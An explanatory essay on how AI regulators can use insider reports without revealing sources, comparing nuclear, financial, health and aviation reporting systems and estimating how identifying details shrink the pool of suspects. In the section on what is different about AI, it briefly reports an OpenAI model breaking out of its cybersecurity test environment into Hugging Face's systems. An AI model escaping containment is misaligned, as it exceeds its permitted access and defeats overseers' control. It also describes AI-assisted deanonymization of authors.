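# How AI oversight bodies can act on insider concerns without exposing sources

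## Insider reports, regulators and the AI bodies that receive them

An insider report is an account of a company's conduct given to a public authority by someone who knows of it through work. The insider may be an employee, contractor, adviser or outside evaluator. Regulators of banks, hospitals and nuclear plants have taken such reports for decades. More recently, governments in Europe and the United States have begun to take them about artificial intelligence. A few companies hold most of the relevant facts about AI, and often only a few people inside each company know a given fact.

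Those small numbers make it hard to act on a report without giving away who made it. Suppose a company plans to test, before release, whether a new AI model could help someone make a biological weapon. With the launch date close, the team skips the test. Six people know: the two engineers who would have run it, their manager, the head of the launch, a company lawyer and an outside evaluator who was waiting for the results. One of them tells a regulator, and the regulator writes to the company asking for the results. The letter names no one, but anyone in the legal department can quickly list the six people who knew. If the letter also gives the date of the meeting at which the team dropped the test, and only three of the six attended, the company can narrow the list to those three.

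The source is the insider who made the report. The group of possible sources, which computer scientists call the anonymity set, is everyone who, given what an observer knows, could have made the report. Any fact that shrinks this group, such as the date of that meeting, is an identifying detail. If the regulator had asked every AI developer for the results of all its pre-release tests, the company would have had no particular reason to think that anyone had talked. But that is a lot of documents to demand over one skipped test, and the regulator needs the legal power to demand them.

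### Three kinds of protection

A promise to protect a source can mean that the regulator does not know the source's name, that it knows the name and keeps it secret, or that the name has become known and the law forbids the employer to punish the source. These three protections are easy to confuse, but they fail in different ways.

The EU AI Office, which supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models, accepts anonymous reports. According to the European Commission, people with a professional connection to such a company can use the Office's online tool to send a report and supporting documents without giving a name, then answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Even the Office does not know who they are. If a court orders it to name the author, or a thief copies its files, there is no name to find unless the author has revealed it. The content of a report can still identify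 its author, however. If only six people knew that a test was skipped, a report about it suggests that one of them was the source.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the country's reactors, mostly relies on secrecy instead. A few people at the agency know who made a report, and they must not reveal the name. Under the procedure in the NRC's *Backgrounder on Allegations* (2023), an Allegation Coordinator controls the files that contain the name, only staff who need the name get it, and the board that decides how to handle a report generally works without it. This protects the worker from gossip and from an employer who asks for the name. But the agency or a court can still decide that the name must be released because of an urgent danger to the public, a court order, a request from Congress, an enforcement hearing or an investigation of deliberate wrongdoing.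 The NRC describes such releases as rare. Workers can ask for a written confidentiality agreement, but the NRC does not grant these routinely. Much the same exceptions apply under an agreement, though for some of them staff must first seek the worker's approval.

The NRC normally expects workers to raise a concern with their employer before bringing it to the agency. This makes sense for safety, since the operator can fix a fault fastest, but it can make the source easier to identify, however securely the agency keeps its files. A manager who heard a complaint about a pump in March will remember it when an inspector asks about the same pump in May.

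Once a source's name is out, the remaining protection is the ban on retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion, legal threats, blacklisting or other harm done to someone for reporting. American law forbids nuclear operators to fire a worker, cut their pay or move them to a worse job for raising a safety concern. The NRC can fine an operator that does so, change its licence or refer the case for prosecution. It cannot restore the worker's job or lost wages, so the worker has to seek those through a separate complaint to the Department of Labor within 180 days. The NRC also has to name the worker to the employer to investigate the retaliation, so it normally declines to investigate for anyone who wants to stay confidential.

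According to the NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024, 41 percent of that year's retaliation claims from reactor workers met the agency's threshold for a plausible case. By the end of April 2025, the NRC had not upheld any retaliation claim made in 2024, but most of those that warranted investigation were still open, and an investigation can take a year. Of the plausible claims already closed, 83 percent ended with the worker withdrawing after an offer of mediation or investigation.

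The threshold can disadvantage careful sources, because a worker has to offer facts indicating that whoever punished them knew about the report. A worker who kept the report secret may have few such facts if the employer correctly guessed who made it.

Retaliation is hard to prove even when nobody has hidden anything. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with it. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that almost no one could prove retaliation in such a case, and that colleagues still at the company draw their own conclusions. Whatever the truth of this dispute, the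 point about colleagues seems right, because a late and uncertain legal remedy does little to persuade the next person to speak.

### Why regulators depend on insiders

Regulators need insider reports, despite the trouble they bring, because they mostly can't find things out for themselves. In the May 2009 version of its *Backgrounder on Allegation Process*, the NRC said it oversaw more than 100 nuclear plants and over 6,000 users of nuclear materials, and admitted that it "can inspect only a fraction" of that licensed activity. The current version drops that sentence and instead calls workers "the first line of defense against accidents". In a 2017 brochure for workers, the agency still acknowledged that its inspectors see only a sample of a plant's daily activity.

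The size of the sample is hard to determine. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticised the NRC, reported that the agency's managers once estimated it at 5 percent of a plant's tests, inspections and maintenance tasks in a year. That figure is old and comes second-hand from a critic, so it should not be given much weight, but the general picture does not depend on it.

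Nuclear power is also close to the best case for inspection, because reactors stay in one place and need a licence, and the regulator has staff to send. The NRC's oversight programme covers 95 reactors, and its basic inspections take thousands of hours for each one, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International's account of the agency's 2025 assessments. Even with that much access, the NRC still asks workers to call with their concerns.

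The NRC received 261 allegations in 2024, including some from operators reporting on themselves and some from its own inspectors. Over the five years to 2024, it substantiated about 22 percent of the concerns about reactors and 47 percent of those about users of nuclear materials. Because the NRC did not substantiate most reactor concerns, any body that takes insider reports should expect to spend much of its time on ones that lead nowhere. But some of the substantiated concerns involve problems that an inspector with a checklist would struggle to see. In 2024, for example, the NRC confirmed reports that people in the operations department of the St. Lucie plant in Florida worked in an atmosphere that discouraged them from raising safety concerns. Fear of speaking up is harder for an inspector to observe than the condition of a valve, and if it is bad enough, people will not mention it to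 the inspector either.

### What is different about AI

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) that AI companies know a great deal that the public does not about their systems' capabilities, safeguards and risks, and had only weak obligations to tell governments any of it. They argued that, without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but that broad confidentiality agreements kept them quiet. One of the thirteen, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI, though the company backed down after press coverage.

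The signatories asked the companies to stop enforcing such promises, to tolerate open criticism, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. They also asked for a "verifiably anonymous process" for raising concerns with a company's board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation. Anonymity mattered to them because five of the thirteen still worked at one of the companies when the letter came out. Four of those five, all at OpenAI, signed as "Anonymous".

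Part of what they asked for now exists. California's frontier AI law, in force since the start of 2026, requires certain developers to set up their own anonymous reporting channels, Bloomberg Government reported. The EU AI Office's inbox is the closest thing to an anonymous way to reach a regulator. Insiders have raised concerns even without perfect channels. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, has summarised 16 anonymous cases from the year to February 2026, involving concerns about safety or leadership at Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

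AI resembles nuclear power in that the facts sit inside a few organisations, but it differs in ways that make sources easier to find. First, many of the dangers that insiders fear break no law. The signatories complained that ordinary whistleblower protection covers illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Sayidali and colleagues give a later example, in which an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is unclear whether any American law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body. A bill before the Senate would cover warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger even if no one has broken a law, but Congress moves slowly. By mid-September 2026, none of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee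 over the summer had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

This gap affects secrecy as well as legal protection. A nuclear inspector needs no special reason to ask about a pump, because the licence covers it and inspectors routinely ask about pumps. When an official asks an AI company about a test that no law required, the question isn't routine, and the company will wonder how the official knew about the test.

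Inspectors are also scarce. The US government's centre for assessing AI models gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described it in November as having no permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. When officials seldom ask questions, each one stands out, and people at the company will try to work out what prompted it.

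The profession is also small, so the official who reads a report may once have worked with its author. The same people move between the big companies, the outside groups that evaluate their models and the public agencies. One of the named signatories of the 2024 letter had already worked at both Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reported on three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026 over alleged sharing of confidential information. One of them said he had been the company's technical contact for an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models.

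### The regulators and the AI oversight bodies

Most experience with handling insider reports comes from outside AI. Besides the NRC, regulators with this experience include the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices securities markets and pays insiders whose information leads to large penalties, and the UK Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises the conduct of banks, insurers and investment firms. Health inspectors also have this experience, and they visit hospitals and care homes both on a schedule and after complaints. In the United States, state agencies do much of this work for the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, and in England the Care Quality Commission does it.

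An AI oversight body here means any public body that receives reports about AI developers or can question them. The strictest AI rules apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. The California and New York laws define these models as those trained using more than 10^26 computing operations.

- **European Union.** The AI Office is part of the European Commission and supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. METR gives August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement.
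- **California.** The attorney general enforces the state's frontier AI law and, around the start of October 2026, sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena over cybersecurity incidents and risks.
- **New York.** The attorney general enforces a similar law, which also provides for an oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services.
- **Washington.** The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, has opened an investigation into safety practices at Anthropic and OpenAI. The small federal centre for testing models, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), works with companies on a voluntary basis. The White House finished a voluntary framework for such tests in August 2026 but had not published it a month later, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported.
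- **London.** The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models for the British government, by agreement with the companies that make them.

The attorneys general and the FTC can compel companies to answer questions, but CAISI and the British institute rely on voluntary cooperation, which a company can reduce after an unwelcome question.

### The steps of the task

An oversight body that wants to use what an insider knows has to complete five steps, in this order. A mistake at any step can expose the source, and the body cannot take back an identifying detail once the company has it.

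1. Receive the report, possibly from someone who will not give a name, and keep a way of asking that person further questions. An intermediary may help: a lawyer, charity or separate agency that stands between source and regulator.
2. Judge whether the report justifies an inquiry, although nobody may be able to check who wrote it.
3. Open the inquiry so that its wording, its timing and the choice of people questioned do not point to the source.
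4. Carry out enough routine inquiries, on a schedule, by lot or across the whole sector, that a company cannot pick out the report-led inquiries, the ones that an insider's report set off.
5. Keep the source's identity out of the files, the court papers and the published findings, including years later, when the officials who made the promise may have moved on.

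## How sources are identified in a small expert community

A company that receives a regulator's letter can list the people who knew the facts in it, then ask which of them seemed unhappy. Before sending the letter, the regulator can go through the same steps to estimate how much suspicion each detail would put on the source.

### Counting the possible sources

Suppose a frontier developer employs 3,000 people, and 400 of them can open a file that describes an alarming test result for a new model. Forty people worked on the project. Nine attended the meeting at which managers decided to release the model anyway, and two of the nine objected. One of the nine tells a regulator, which then mentions the meeting in a letter to the company.

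Everyone in the room remembers which two of the nine attendees objected. Suppose the managers think an objector is ten times as likely to report as someone who kept quiet. Each objector then counts as ten and each of the other seven as one, for a total of 27. Each objector carries 10/27 of the suspicion, or 37 percent, and each other attendee carries 1/27, or about 4 percent. If the company suspected all nine equally, each would carry 11 percent.

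If the regulator leaves out the meeting, asks only about the test result, and words the question so that anyone on the project could have prompted it, the group of possible sources grows to 40. The two objectors still count as ten each and the other 38 people as one each. The total is 58, so each objector's share falls to 10/58, or 17 percent. The same calculation works for the wider groups.

| Narrowest fact in the regulator's letter | Possible sources | Suspicion on each objector | Suspicion on each other person |
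|---|---|---|---|
| Something any employee might know | 3,000 | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| The contents of the file | 400 | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| Details of the project | 40 | 17% | 1.7% |
| The meeting | 9 | 37% | 3.7% |

No version of the letter contains the source's name, so removing names from a letter does little to protect a source. Omitting a single detail, the meeting, cuts the suspicion on each objector by more than half.

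The factor of ten is invented, and the result depends on it. If the managers think objectors are only twice as likely to report, leaving out the meeting cuts each objector's share from 18 percent to 5 percent. If they think objectors are fifty times as likely, it cuts the share only from 47 percent to 36 percent. Careful drafting therefore protects sources much less when managers are already convinced that objectors are the ones who talk to regulators.

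These calculations also assume that the company is sure somebody reported. If it puts the chance at one in five, perhaps because the regulator often asks such questions at random, the probability that any given objector was the source drops from 17 percent to about 3 percent.

A 37 percent suspicion would not prove anything in court, but an employer doesn't need proof to leave someone out of the next meeting, and it may well pick the wrong person. In the example, the managers themselves would put the chance that neither objector was the source at 26 percent. The two objectors would still be the first to suffer, so a regulator that names the meeting endangers people who never contacted it.

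### What the regulator's own questions reveal

The regulator writes its own letters, so it controls this part of the problem best, but good investigative habits do harm here. Precise questions are harder to dodge. A company can answer "Do you test your models before release?" with promotional material, whereas "Why did you cancel the test planned for 4 March?" calls for a specific answer. The date makes the second question effective, but the company can also infer from it how much the regulator knows.

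Some identifying details look harmless to an outsider. An official may not realise that only one team uses a certain abbreviation, or that a document's error rate was 12 percent in the first draft and 9 percent in every later one. Anyone at the company who sees the 12 percent figure will know that the source read the first draft. The official usually can't check how many people knew a fact without asking the company, so the safest person to ask is the source, if the regulator can still reach them.

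Requests for documents can also identify a source, because most companies keep records of who opens each file. In the example, 400 people could open the file, but perhaps only 25 ever did. If the regulator asks for the file by its title, the company can look up those 25. If it asks for every test result since January, it gets the same file among many others, and the company has no single file's access record to check. The regulator should also avoid showing the company its own copy, since a copy may carry marks that identify the person who printed or downloaded it.

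The timing of an oversight body's letter can narrow the group of possible sources even when the wording is vague. If the letter arrives three days after a company meeting, only the people who had heard about the meeting by then could have prompted it. A month later, the attendees have told their teams and somebody has circulated the minutes. Waiting therefore protects the source, but it may be useless if the company plans to release the model within a week.

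### Access records and earlier objections

Managers at West Suffolk Hospital in England used access records and earlier objections to look for the writer of an anonymous letter, and they appear to have accused the wrong doctor. The widower of a patient who had died at the hospital received the letter in October 2018. It concerned an error in her treatment and, as the managers deduced, an incident the year before in which an anaesthetist had medicated himself for back pain while responsible for an anaesthetised patient. The hospital had already investigated the error and told the family and the coroner about it. The managers decided that the letter was malicious and set out to find who wrote it.

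NHS England's *West Suffolk Review* (2021), by the independent reviewer Christine Outram, describes how the hospital trust tried to find out who had sent an anonymous letter to a patient's family. The trust assumed that the sender had looked up the family's address in the patient's electronic notes. System logs showed that 201 members of staff had opened those notes. The trust cut the list to 131, by a process that Outram found opaque, and wrote to all 131 to ask why they had opened them. Many were doctors and nurses who had treated the patient and could not believe they were being asked.

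The managers then cut the 131 to seven. Their criteria included having no clear reason to open the notes and knowing about the matters in the letter. Several witnesses said, however, that almost everyone in the anaesthetic team had heard something about the self-medication. No one Outram interviewed could fully explain how the list had become so short. Five of the seven were consultants who had treated the patient or had given a reason for opening her notes. One of the five gave fingerprints, and the managers cleared that person. The other four stayed under suspicion despite having good reasons to open the notes. Three of them had complained to managers about the self-medication, and the fourth had raised other concerns about the same anaesthetist.

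This example involves real people. The records produced a long list of little use, which then seems to have been shortened mainly by looking at who had objected earlier. The long list may not have included the author, because the address also appeared on paper notes and printed labels around the hospital, and anyone could use the shared computers in the operating theatres without logging in.

The managers asked the seven for fingerprints and handwriting samples. Six refused to give fingerprints, and the hospital warned them in writing that refusing without a reason could count as evidence against them. A handwriting expert compared samples from five people with the writing on the envelope and thought it "more likely than not" that one of them had written it, which was the fourth of five levels on his scale. Nobody had told him that there had once been 131 suspects. A resemblance that stands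 out among five people may not stand out among 131. The suspect hired a second expert, who disputed the finding.

One of the seven, an anaesthetist whom the review calls Dr C, had earlier sent the chair of the hospital's board an email marked "In Confidence" about the self-medication. The chair passed it to the chief executive without asking Dr C. In March 2019 the hospital opened disciplinary proceedings against her over her conduct, and later added the charge that she had written the anonymous letter. She was off sick for about six months. The hospital dropped the case about 20 months after it began. Outram did not try to establish who wrote the letter, but said she did not believe it was Dr C.

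Outram called the requests for fingerprints "incendiary" and the search disproportionate. She wrote that the managers should have asked why someone had felt unable to raise the matter openly. The review came out in December 2021, more than three years after the letter. The Bury Mercury reported that by then the chief executive had stepped down and the hospital had announced that its medical director and chief operating officer would leave their posts. The hospital apologised to the staff and families.

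Dr C's case shows why a regulator should find out, before using a report, whether the source or anyone else has raised the same matter inside the company. If so, those people are already easy to suspect, and the regulator's letter needs to be broader. This applies even if the source never objected, because the company may punish a colleague who did.

### Managers who keep looking

Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, tried twice in 2016 to find out who had written an anonymous letter, the second time after colleagues had advised him to leave it alone. Barclays had a written policy against unmasking whistleblowers and a team to enforce it. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined him in 2018, and its *Final Notice* has the most detailed chronology.

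On 21 June 2016 a Barclays board member received a letter from "John Q. Public", who claimed to be a long-standing shareholder and questioned the bank's hiring of a senior executive and Staley's part in it. Three days later the New York office received a second letter with similar complaints, from people who described themselves as employees. According to Hamblin (2019), in *NYDFS fines Barclays US$15 million for Staley's pursuit of informant*, they signed it "Concerned FIGers", after the bank's Financial Institutions Group. If the signature was honest, it narrowed the possible senders from the whole bank to one division before anyone began looking for them.

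On 28 June Staley asked the bank's security staff to find out who had written the first letter. The next day he met the heads of compliance, legal affairs and human resources, was told that the letters might count as whistleblowing and that he should not try to identify who wrote them, and stopped. On 8 July compliance staff told him that the allegations looked unsubstantiated so far and that they would not try to identify an author in this case. He took this to mean that the first letter was no longer protected. He did not check, and on 11 July he told the security staff that he had clearance to resume.

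They sent the envelope to a colleague in the United States, whose outside contacts had supplied the date, time, place and cost of the postage by 27 July. The security staff then tried and failed to get video of the purchase, and on 3 August they told Staley that they had failed to identify the author.

Hamblin reports, citing the New York regulator's order, that the outside contacts included an inspector from the US Postal Inspection Service. Someone on the bank's side had told the inspector that the letter was "a threat to the bank" and possibly involved a crime. Nobody mentioned that the letter was about a hiring decision. An AI developer could make a security claim like this more convincingly, because thieves and foreign governments do want its secrets. An oversight body should expect that a company looking for a source may describe the search as a security investigation, and may sincerely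 believe it is one.

Staley's excuse shows a gap in the bank's policy. The policy protected employees, and he reasoned that "John Q. Public" was a shareholder. But nobody could know whether the policy covered the letter's author without first identifying them. The bank's whistleblowing team had seen this problem and treated all anonymous letters alike. The FCA notes that UK rules required banks to protect reports from "any person" starting that September.

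In May 2018 the two UK regulators fined Staley a total of £642,430, about 14 percent of the £4.6 million that the PRA counted as his annual pay. By Hamblin's account, Barclays also took back £500,000 of Staley's bonus. The PRA placed his behaviour at the lower end of seriousness, though it thought the harm to whistleblowing would have been high if he had found the author. In December 2018 New York's Department of Financial Services fined the bank $15 million, as the BBC's *Barclays fined $15m for whistleblowing breach* reported.

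A less conspicuous measure may be more useful to copy. The Bank of England announced that Barclays would have to tell UK regulators every year, until the end of 2020, about any case in which it had tried to identify an anonymous whistleblower. Without such a duty, a regulator may never learn of a search. Barclays' board learned of Staley's search only in early 2017, months after it had failed.

### People whose job is to talk to outsiders

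The letters at Barclays and West Suffolk went to a board member, an employee and a widower, not to a regulator. The alleged recipient was not a regulator either in the case of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around 1 October 2026. The Wall Street Journal's sources said that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

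CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* quotes OpenAI's statement that its investigation "confirmed that these individuals mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The company said it had found a pattern of misconduct and a breach of trust.

In a joint letter, the researchers said they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026) collect their individual accounts in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*. Jasmine Wang said she had opened an executive's email by accident, because of an error by the company's IT staff, and reported it within minutes. Mikita Balesni said he had heard that the company no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. The third, Tomek Korbak, had been a point of contact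 for METR's investigation.

Turner, Scorah and Koch are advocates who say they help AI whistleblowers. They write that OpenAI repeated its accusation without further evidence. That is a fair complaint about what the public has seen, but it doesn't establish that the accusation is false. An outsider can't tell from these statements whether the researchers broke a reasonable rule, an unclear one, or none.

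A company knows who its contacts with outside evaluators are because it chose them. If a contact tells an evaluator such as METR something in the normal course of work, and a regulator then asks the company about the same thing, there may be only two or three possible sources. The company will suspect the contact first, even if the regulator got its information elsewhere. When a regulator uses facts that an evaluator also has, it should count the evaluator's contacts among the people it could expose.

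### Identifying authors from their writing

In April 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper asked Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, who had written an unpublished 125-word passage of hers, and it named her. She had turned off anything that could link the chat to her, and a friend got the same answer on his computer. Other companies' models guessed other writers, she reported in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. Claude failed to identify people who had never published under their real names, according to Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026).

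Larger tests have also found that identification depends on how much an author has published and how much text is available. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested whether current models could identify an author from a single text. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, identified who wrote about 30 percent of a set of Reddit comments. It did so for 14 percent of stories under 500 words and 43 percent of stories over 4,000 words, though each group had only about 30 stories. *AuthBench* (2026) asked smaller models to find other texts by the same writer. One model's first five guesses included a correct text 14 percent of the time for short documents and 54 percent of the time for the longest.

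Those tests search among everyone a model has read. An employer starts with a short list, which narrows the search but does not make identification reliable. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave a model news articles without bylines, up to 500 earlier articles by each suspect, and measurements of style such as sentence length and the share of words used only once. Half of the test articles came from people who were not suspects. On a scale where 1 is perfect and both missed authors and false accusations lower the score, the model scored 0.83 with one suspect, 0.60 with three and 0.36 with ten.

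The last figure is the most relevant here because ten suspects is close to the nine people at the imaginary meeting. That figure is too low to justify accusing anyone, but the test used GPT-4.1, a model from spring 2025, and today's models would probably do better.

Personal details can identify an author, as can writing style. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, mostly used what people had written about their work, education and interests. They took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, removed the links and names, and had an AI agent search the web for each person. The agent correctly identified 226 of them and named the wrong person 25 times, at a cost of $1 to $4 per user. These users had never tried to hide their identities, so the success rate would be lower for someone who had.

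Another of their tests is closer to an insider report because it used people's descriptions of their own work. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about how they used AI at work, after removing some identifying passages. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. Despite the redactions, it identified nine, got two wrong and gave no answer for the other 22. The researchers had to judge the matches by hand, so these figures are uncertain.

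People were easier to identify when they had revealed more about themselves. The team matched pairs of Reddit profiles by the films that people discussed. With nine in ten of its matches correct, it linked 3 percent of users who had mentioned one film in both profiles and 48 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more. A larger pool of candidates offered only limited protection. When the team matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts at the same level of accuracy, its success rate fell from 68 to 55 percent as the number of candidates rose from 1,000 to 89,000.

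None of these experiments reproduces the case that matters most to an oversight body, in which an employer has a report of a few hundred words, a handful of suspects and years of each suspect's emails and chat messages. A short report gives the employer less text to compare, but the private archive makes identification easier and removes the protection that Semafor found for people who have published nothing. It seems reasonable to assume that a current model could offer a useful hint about who wrote a short report, but it would be reckless to treat that hint as proof.

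In a small group, a hint can be enough to identify a source. Suppose a comparison of writing style triples the odds that a particular one of the two objectors is the author. If the author must be one of the nine people at the meeting, the probability that it is this person rises from 37 to 64 percent. If the author could be any of the 40 people on the project, the probability rises from 17 to 38 percent. If the author could be any of the company's 3,000 employees, it reaches only 1 percent.

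The company can compare writing styles only if it gets hold of the source's words, so a regulator can remove most of this risk by never quoting a report or passing it on. Rewriting the text also helps. When Zhang and Zhang had a model rewrite articles to remove the features that had identified their writers, the score with one suspect fell from 0.83 to 0.56, which is close to guessing. An ordinary paraphrase lowered it only to 0.76. Sources can also rewrite their own reports this way, though an employee of an AI company should not use that company's chatbot to do it. But the rewriting was meant to preserve each article's meaning, so a rewritten report would still include details such as a meeting that nine people attended.

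## Receiving a report from someone who will not give a name

A regulator largely decides how much it will know about its sources when it sets up its reporting channels. It can run a web inbox that takes reports without names. It can accept reports from lawyers who know their clients' identities. It can learn the name itself and restrict it to a few officials, as the NRC does. Or it can have an intermediary take the insider's report and pass on the information without the name.

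A regulator can offer several of these at once, and probably should, because insiders fear different things. Someone who still works at the company may refuse to give their name to anyone, while someone who left last year may be happy to talk to an official by phone.

### Asking questions without knowing the name

A regulator cannot reply to an anonymous letter. If the letter mentions "the March results" and the company produced three sets of results in March, the regulator has to guess which set the writer meant.

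A two-way inbox lets an official question an insider who will not give a name. The insider writes the report on a web form, attaches any documents and receives a random code. The insider can enter the code later to read the official's questions and answer them, so neither side needs the other's email address or phone number. The EU AI Office's tool works this way. So does Third Opinion, an advice service for AI staff that AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, opened in late 2024. *Launching Third Opinion* describes the set-up. The service runs on GlobaLeaks, free software that newsrooms and charities use, and people reach it through Tor, a network that hides a visitor's internet address from the site. AIWI deletes each conversation after 21 days of inactivity, or sooner if the person asks. It warns that a court might force it to hand over anything it has not yet deleted.

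An inbox like this hides the sender's connection but doesn't remove identifying details from the message, and it can't protect someone who writes from a work laptop that the employer monitors. Follow-up also depends on the insider logging in again, which a frightened person may never do, so the most important questions should be on the first form.

### What a good intake officer asks

The officer should first ask who else knows. A number and a rough description are enough ("six people, mostly on the launch team"), and the officer shouldn't ask an anonymous source for a list of names, because the source's own name would probably be on it. It is also useful to ask whether more people know another fact that would reveal the same problem. In the example of the skipped weapons test, six people knew that the team had dropped it, but perhaps thirty saw a launch checklist with the test missing. A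 regulator that knows this can ask for launch checklists.

As the West Suffolk case showed, the officer also needs to know whether anyone has raised the matter inside the company. Often someone will have. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, said in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that more than 70 percent of people who go to the SEC have first raised their concern internally. If the source complained in an email, the officer should ask when, to whom and in what words, so that the regulator's letter doesn't repeat a phrase a manager has already read.

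Then the officer should ask the source which details would identify her, such as a phrase that only she uses. Companies can now search for such details quickly. According to AIWI, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT in February 2026 that could read internal messages, email and documents. The team used it to compare leaked news articles with internal communications and work out which employees had access to the information. A company could compare a regulator's letter with its internal communications in the same way.

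The officer can use these answers to list what the regulator must never repeat, and attach the list to the report so that an official drafting a letter six months later will see it. A big advantage of a two-way inbox is that, if the source is still checking it, the officer can also show her the proposed question and ask whether it would point to her.

The officer should avoid asking the source to go back for one more document, because the company's records will show someone opening that file shortly before the regulator's letter arrived. The officer should also avoid promising complete secrecy when a court could order the regulator to hand over its files.

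### The SEC's route through a lawyer

The SEC lets an insider stay anonymous and still qualify for an award if a lawyer submits the report. The procedure comes from *Procedures for submitting original information* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024) and a companion rule, *Confidentiality of submissions* (FindLaw, 2025).

1. The insider fills in the SEC's form for tips, signs it under penalty of perjury and gives it to the lawyer.
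2. The lawyer verifies the insider's identity and checks the form. The lawyer must certify that, as far as he or she knows, the information is true, correct and complete.
3. The insider agrees that the lawyer may give the SEC the signed form if the SEC suspects deliberate lies. The insider cannot waive this condition.
4. The lawyer sends the information to the SEC with the lawyer's own name and contact details, but without the client's name.
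5. If the SEC asks for the signed form because it suspects deliberate lies, the lawyer must supply it within seven calendar days.
6. If the case ends in penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC publishes a notice, and the insider has 90 days to claim an award. The insider must give a name on the claim form, and the SEC verifies it before paying.

The signed form makes lying risky, because a liar can be identified and tied to a sworn statement. An honest insider doesn't have to give the SEC a name until there is an award to collect, and can stay anonymous for good by giving up the award. Officials can call the insider's lawyer with questions, which is faster than waiting for someone to check an inbox.

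A lawyer can also stop an insider from writing something reckless. But the insider has to find one, and lawyers cost money. US law entitles successful SEC whistleblowers to between 10 and 30 percent of the proceeds, so a lawyer may work for a share of the award. An AI oversight body that pays no awards would have to depend on charities for free lawyers or pay for the advice itself.

The seven-day rule applies when the SEC suspects a lie, but an honest report can look like a lie if the company has hidden the evidence well. An AI body that copied the rule could have a senior official from outside the investigation decide whether the suspicion is strong enough to justify demanding the form.

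### Letting a few officials know the name

A confidential report is easier to investigate than an anonymous one. Officials can interview the source, check that she worked on the project and notice if she has reported before. They can also warn her before they send a letter.

A confidential report puts the source's name in a government file. AI is a small field and officials may know the source personally, so a body that takes confidential reports should tell each source which officials will learn the name, and let the source object to any of them before giving it. A source can also start in the anonymous inbox and give a name later, after seeing how the officials behave, but cannot become anonymous again after giving it.

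### What NASA does for pilots

American aviation has used an intermediary since the 1970s. In 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* recounts that a crew from another airline had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and barely missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but those at other airlines never heard about the incident. The airline also told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, but the FAA did not know what to do with the information, according to *Secret is safe*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA.

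After the crash, the FAA and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. Under the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, an older version of the programme's rules, the reporter's name goes on a tear-off strip. NASA can use the strip to contact the reporter with questions, then stamps it with the time and sends it back as a receipt.

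NASA's analysts remove anything that could identify the reporter, directly or indirectly. They may replace an airport's name with "Airport ZZZ", for example. In NASA's similar system for railways, analysts also delete dates and times or make them vaguer, according to NASA's *Confidentiality* page. Other agencies and airlines can then study the reports in a public database. According to a NASA briefing (2021), the FAA offers reporters limited immunity from enforcement and has promised not to use the reports to discipline anyone.

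People use the system. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, filed with the US budget office in 2025, projected about 126,000 aviation reports that year, at a cost of about $3 million. About 107,000 of them would come through airlines, which collect reports from their own staff and forward them, so employers have already seen most of what NASA receives. The other 19,000 or so better indicate how many people will go straight to an intermediary, though some of those people may also have told their employers.

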